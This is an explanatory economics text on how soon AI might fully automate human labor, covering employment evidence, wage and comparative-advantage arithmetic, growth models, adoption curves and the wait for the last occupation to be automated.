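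AI may not have caused the fall in employment among young workers. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found similar declines in Denmark, but these were not closely linked to firms' adoption of generative AI. If AI were replacing junior staff, firms that used it should have cut more of those jobs than other firms. Karger and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Davis, which found that employment in highly exposed US sectors had lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022 but that wages there had not fallen. A simple drop in demand for those workers would normally reduce both employment and wages.

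At the present level of use, AI's effects on employment should be small. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect about 14 percent of the economy's tasks and that people used it about 10 percent of the time on those tasks, which comes to 1.4 percent of all work. Their three scenarios start from this level and hardly differ before the end of 2027, so the employment figures for late 2026 are compatible with all of them, including the one in which nearly a fifth of cognitive workers are unemployed by 2030.

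In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Korinek says he expects the next year or two to show how quickly AI is improving and spreading. Other economic shocks could obscure the early signs. In the substantial scenario, unemployment among cognitive workers rises by only 1.6 percentage points by 2030, and an ordinary recession could easily cause the same increase.

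## A worked example of the time between the milestones

This example begins on the day that human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives. Machines can now do every task better than people and, at that day's wages, more cheaply. A general-purpose machine costs $2 an hour to build and run, the average wage is $30 an hour, and people work in 867 occupations. The dollar figures are illustrative, but the count of occupations comes from the US government.

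If an occupation counts as a task, full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives on the same day as human-level machine intelligence. But people still have their jobs, so labor has not yet been fully automated in practice.

### Cheaper than which wage?

Suppose the machine does in one hour farm work that takes a person two hours. At $30 an hour, the person costs $60 for work the machine does for $2. But a person who accepted less than $1 an hour would be cheaper than the machine. In general, if a machine costs *c* an hour and does in that time what takes a person *h* hours, the person is cheaper at any wage below *c* ÷ *h*. Because the machine's work is also better, employers would choose the person only at a still lower wage.

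The cost condition therefore depends on wages, which the machines can push down. If they displaced so many people that wages fell to 90 cents an hour, machines would no longer be cheaper. Under a literal reading of the definitions, the economy would then have lost both HLMI and FAOL, although no machine had become worse. The surveys don't specify which wage to use. The wage before the machines spread is the more sensible choice, since otherwise reaching a milestone could lead to its loss. That wage still varies between countries, and where farm workers earn less than $1 an hour, the machine isn't cheaper even at the start.

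Economic models often include the same comparison. In Korinek and colleagues' model, each piece of work goes to labor or capital, whichever can do it at lower cost, so a change in wages can move work in either direction.

Falling wages also weaken the incentive to automate long before they reach $1 an hour. Suppose that converting a job costs an employer $20,000. A person who works 2,000 hours a year at $30 an hour costs $60,000, and the machine does the same work in 1,000 hours for $2,000, so the conversion pays for itself in about four months. At $3 an hour, the person costs $6,000 a year, the employer saves only $4,000, and the conversion takes five years to pay for itself. Minimum-wage laws limit this effect because most American employers cannot legally pay less than $7.25 an hour, though self-employed people can earn less.

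### When comparative advantage protects jobs

People can keep working even when machines are better at everything, if machine time is scarce. Suppose the same machine can also design computer chips, and does in an hour what takes a person 100 hours. There are so few machines that chip companies pay $60 an hour to rent one, although it costs only $2 an hour to build and run.

Two hours of human farm work free a machine for an hour of chip design, so each human hour is worth up to $30. An hour of human chip design frees only a hundredth of a machine hour, worth 60 cents. It therefore pays to have people farm and machines design chips. Economists say that people have a comparative advantage in farming because it is the work in which they are least far behind the machines.

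The arrangement lasts only while machine time stays expensive. A rent of $60 gives companies a strong reason to build more machines. As they do, the rent falls towards $2 and the value of an hour of farm work falls towards $1. At $1 an hour, a full-time worker earns $2,000 a year. Machines might make food and clothing much cheaper, but housing could still cost more than that. People with other income, such as dividends or a government payment, could survive but might not bother to work for that wage.

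Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, describe a common metaphor in which people are to advanced AI as ants are to people. Even a vastly more capable party has limited time, so it may gain from leaving some work to the less capable one. This is a reason to expect some exchange between AI and people, but not to expect people to be paid well.

Whether comparative advantage can protect jobs after HLMI also depends on what "more cheaply" means in the definition of HLMI. While machines rent for $60 an hour, a farm worker who earns $29 is cheaper than a machine. If "more cheaply" refers to market prices, machines don't meet the cost condition for farm work, and HLMI has not arrived. If it refers to the cost of building and running a machine, HLMI has arrived and the farm worker still has a job.

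### What growth models predict

Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) works out the long-run result. The model assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning that people know how to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing. It also assumes that total computing power grows without limit. This AGI is easier to reach than HLMI because it has no cost condition, so a system that used a billion dollars of computing to give one haircut would count.

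Restrepo separates bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, from supplementary work, which might include hospitality and live performance. An economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of supplementary work, but it needs more and more bottleneck work unless that work becomes ever more expensive.

In the long run, machines do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose machines have a comparative advantage in designing chips and people in farming. If each did only that work, the economy would have ever more chip designs but the same amount of food, because the number of machines keeps growing and the number of people does not. The economy does better if some of the new machines farm. From then on, a farm worker's wage equals the value of the computing that the worker saves, as in the $1 example.

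If machines do some of all work, total output is

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *H*),

where *Q* is the economy's computing power, *H* is the computing power needed to replace every worker, and *A* is the output from each unit of computing. People then add to output in the same way as an extra data center would. Their share of income is *H* ÷ (*Q* + *H*), which is 10 percent when *Q* is nine times *H* and 1 percent when it is 99 times *H*. It approaches zero as computing grows, even though wages themselves do not.

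People may always do some supplementary work, because their wages are too low to justify using computing power for it. Full automation might therefore never happen in Restrepo's economy, even if nobody cared whether a person or a machine did the work.

Computing could stay scarce for some time. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers could perform about 10²¹ operations a second as of 2023, and that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. If a machine needed as much computing as a brain, those computers could have replaced between 1,000 and 100,000 people. Replacing 3.5 billion workers would take 15 to 22 doublings of that capacity, or 15 to 22 years at one doubling a year. This is only a rough guide to how long scarcity might protect wages, because some of those doublings have already happened and AI may need much more or much less computing than a brain does.

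Korinek and Suh, in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find a worse outcome for workers. They divide work into very small tasks that differ in how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines can do increasingly complex tasks each year, and in any task they can do, one unit of capital replaces one worker. The tasks are complements, so doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another. Machines can do 61 percent of tasks at the start.

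| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | One percent of the remaining tasks become automatable each year, so some always remain | Rise indefinitely |
| Baseline AGI | Every task after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task after five years | Collapse after about three years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks within a few years, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year nine |

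Wages collapse before machines can do everything because people can become too numerous for the tasks that still need them. The simulation starts with 4.6 units of capital per worker, so workers supply one unit in every 5.6. If that ratio stayed the same, people would become too numerous once fewer than 18 percent (1 ÷ 5.6) of tasks still needed a person. The surplus workers would have to compete with machines, which would lower everyone's pay. Building more capital delays this point because a larger economy needs more work done on the remaining human tasks. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes the process as a race between automation and capital accumulation, and notes that wages can fall even if full automation never comes.

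In both AGI scenarios, output eventually grows by 18 percent a year. This figure comes almost directly from an assumption that each unit of capital produces 0.5 units of output a year. Subtracting 0.1 for wear and 0.04 for people's impatience to consume, then dividing by 2 for their reluctance to postpone consumption, gives 0.18. If each unit produced 0.3 instead, growth would be 8 percent.

Restrepo finds that workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI as before it, where "before" means an economy with no computing at all. Otherwise, some of them could set up a community without AGI and produce what they used to. This is compatible with Korinek and Suh, whose parameters imply that the wage falls 64 percent, from 1.40 at the start to 0.50 after the collapse, because in their model the wage would also be 0.50 if machines could do nothing. Workers would end up no worse off than without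 machines but far worse off than today, when they benefit from machines that can do only part of the work.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, also doubt that workers would gain if today's partial automation became full automation. They point out that scarce inputs such as rare minerals could limit growth. A community without AGI would have to compete for those inputs with a much richer economy.

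Neither model has an adoption lag like the one that slowed automatic telephone switching. When Restrepo assumes that computing is scarce, firms wait to automate until it pays, so the cost condition is not yet met while they wait. When firms lack the know-how instead, they automate as soon as they have it. Estimating how long people keep jobs that machines already do better and more cheaply would require adding a rule for how adoption spreads.

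### From half the work to 99 percent

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped logistic curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as only the most reluctant or difficult users remain. If *s* is the share of work that employers have handed to machines and *t* is the number of years since that share was 50 percent, then

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = e^(*kt*),

where *k* is the growth rate of the ratio between converted and unconverted work. At 99 percent the ratio is 99, so the time from 50 to 99 percent is

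*t* = ln 99 ÷ *k*.

With *k* at 0.15 a year, the time is 4.595 ÷ 0.15, or about 31 years. AT&T's dial telephones spread slightly more slowly, at 0.12 a year, between 1930 and 1940.

At that rate, machines reach 90 percent of the work after 15 years, 99 percent after 31 and 99.9 percent after 46. In an economy with 160 million jobs, the 1 percent left after 31 years is 1.6 million jobs. The curve never reaches 100 percent, but less than one job remains after 126 years. Two forecasters could agree on everything about the technology and still give dates a century apart if one means "nearly all jobs" and the other means "every job."

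Korinek and colleagues use faster curves in their three scenarios for 2030. They start all three from an estimated 10 percent use in mid-2026. They based that estimate on Census Bureau surveys, which found that 18 percent of US firms used AI in late 2025, but set it lower because those firms use AI for only some of their work. The rates below follow from the shares they assume for 2030.

| Scenario | Share of use in 2030 | Growth rate *k* | Years from 50 to 99 percent |
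|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 20% | 0.23 | 20 |
| Substantial | 40% | 0.51 | 9 |
| Extreme | 60% | 0.74 | 6 |

These curves include people who use AI as an assistant and keep their jobs. Replacing workers usually requires more reorganization than assisting them, so full automation may happen more slowly than these rates.

### Waiting for the last occupation

The word "every" has a similar effect when we count occupations instead of jobs. The current US classification, from 2018, has 867 detailed occupations (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2024). Suppose that each takes an average of ten years to go from automatable to fully automated, and that these lags are independent and exponentially distributed. An occupation that still employs people then has the same chance of being fully automated in the next year, however long it has already lasted.

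With 867 occupations left, the expected wait for the first to disappear is 10 ÷ 867 years, or about four days. The next takes 10 ÷ 866 years on average, and so on until the last, which takes ten years by itself. The expected total is

10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/867) ≈ 10 × (ln 867 + 0.577) ≈ 73 years.

Half of the occupations are automated within about seven years, but the final ten together take 29 years on average. Chance alone gives the total time an 80 percent range of 59 to 90 years.

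The assumption of independence strongly affects the result. One law could open several professions to machines at once, and a system that can run an accounts office can probably run a payroll office too. If many occupations are automated together, there are fewer separate waits and less chance that one of them will be extremely long.

| How the lags are related (average of ten years in each case) | Expected wait for the last occupation |
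|---|---|
| All 867 are independent | 73 years |
| Half of the average lag is common to all occupations and half is independent | 42 years |
| The 23 major groups in the classification are independent, but occupations within each group convert together | 37 years |
| All occupations convert together | 10 years |

The exponential distribution also allows for some very long lags. If the lags were independent but followed a bell curve, with an average of ten years and a standard deviation of three, the last occupation would take only about 20 years. The answer also depends on how finely statisticians divide up jobs. With the original assumptions, a list of 10,000 occupations gives 98 years, although the economy is the same.

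The 73-year result is close to the 69-year gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts in the 2023 survey only by coincidence. The average lag of ten years was an arbitrary choice, and an average of five would have given 37 years. The survey gap is also between two feasibility dates, whereas this calculation measures adoption. The word "every" doesn't help explain why respondents put FAOL later either, because HLMI requires every task and there are far more tasks than occupations.

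### The case for a short gap

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) says that many heads of AI companies expect very capable AI to transform society quickly, and disagrees with them. Its example is Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's prediction that AI could compress a century of progress into a few years. The prediction is mainly about science, but the same reasoning applies to jobs.

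Competition is the main reason to expect a short gap. Suppose a company takes 100 days to develop a product, and the chief executive's decisions take one of those days. If machines do everything else a thousand times faster, the other 99 days shrink to about 2.4 hours, and the total is 1.1 days, almost all of it spent waiting for the chief executive. A rival that also automates the chief executive's job finishes in 0.1 days, eleven times faster. As Growiec argued about partial automation, the last human steps become more valuable when machines do the rest, so employers have a strong reason to automate them too.

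A new competitor can also start without employees and avoid the cost of reorganizing an existing business. When Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026, 52 percent expected that by 2030 AI would be able to run a small online business with no employees as well as a skilled professional could. This suggests that many people find such companies plausible, though it doesn't measure what AI can do.

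The other argument is that AI with the abilities of HLMI could do most of the work of adopting it. Firms were slow to adopt earlier technologies partly because people had to redesign products, rewrite procedures and train staff. AT&T's automatic switches, for example, could not redesign the company's billing system. If machines can do every task, they can do this work too, and they can also prepare the safety evidence that a regulator wants.

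The best evidence for this side is how quickly people have taken up AI so far. Korinek and colleagues note that even their extreme scenario, with 60 percent use, implies slower growth in use than leading language models have had recently. But signing up for a chatbot takes a few minutes and does not require anyone to give up a job, so the speed of chatbot adoption is weak evidence about how fast employers will replace people.

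### The case for a long gap

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They argue that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, use of AI lags decades behind what is technically possible. One of their examples is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

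That failure helps explain why hospitals test new tools slowly. They cannot tell in advance which tools will fail, so the trials delay good tools too. The failure itself is not an adoption lag after HLMI, because a tool that misses most cases is not better than a doctor.

In their November 2026 essay, Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but argue that human and organizational change will set the pace of its effects. In their example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the need to check for harm.

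Delays like these weaken the argument about the chief executive. Suppose the company spends five of its 100 days waiting for a regulator or a customer, and machines cannot shorten that wait. The company then takes 6.1 days with a human chief executive and 5.1 days without one. Automating the top job makes the company only 20 percent faster, instead of eleven times faster. Some companies would still automate it, but competition would no longer force them to. The law can also be an obstacle. Delaware, where many large US companies are registered, requires directors to be human.

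Supporters of a short gap can reply that capable AI would shorten the outside delays too, for example by predicting a drug's effects so accurately that smaller trials were enough. Kapoor and colleagues agree this is worth pursuing and ask what stands in the way of testing drugs by computer simulation. But a regulator would first need evidence that the simulations were reliable, and some of that evidence would have to come from ordinary trials. A drug meant to prevent heart attacks over ten years is hard to test in less time.

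Another argument for delay is cost. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision can already do, which found that employing people would still make economic sense for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. At that rate, a system becomes a thousand times cheaper in ten years and a million times cheaper in twenty, so some of the tasks in the estimate must be extremely expensive to automate. The analysis looked at systems built for particular tasks, whereas a general-purpose machine could spread its development cost over many employers and become affordable sooner. In any case, the cost condition means that such tasks delay HLMI itself rather than lengthen the wait that follows it.

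### Changing the numbers

Much of the disagreement is about what the lag consists of. Suppose that six years of the ten-year average are work, such as redesigning a business and testing the machines, and four are spent waiting for people to agree. If machines do the work ten times faster, the average lag falls to 0.6 + 4 = 4.6 years, and the expected wait for the last of 867 independent occupations falls from 73 years to 34. Speeding up the work further can cut the average lag by at most another 0.6 years, because the four years of waiting remain. If competition also cuts those four years to one, the average lag falls to 1.6 years and the expected wait for the last occupation to about 12.

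The next table applies these views to the model economy. The growth rate for the short gap comes from Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, and the other inputs are illustrative.

| | Short gap | Starting example | Long gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate of adoption, *k* | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Years from 50 to 99 percent of work | 6 | 31 | 46 |
| Average lag for an occupation | 2 years | 10 years | 20 years |
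| How occupations convert | In 23 groups | Independently | Independently |
| Expected wait for the last occupation | 7 years | 73 years | 147 years |

All three columns assume that every occupation eventually disappears. If even one survives because people want a human to do it, the wait in the last row never ends, though the time to reach 99 percent of work may hardly change. The short-gap column also assumes that factories can supply enough robots, which alone could take more than seven years. The long-gap column assumes that institutions stay as slow as they are now, but Kapoor and colleagues founded a research organization in November 2026 partly to help reform them.
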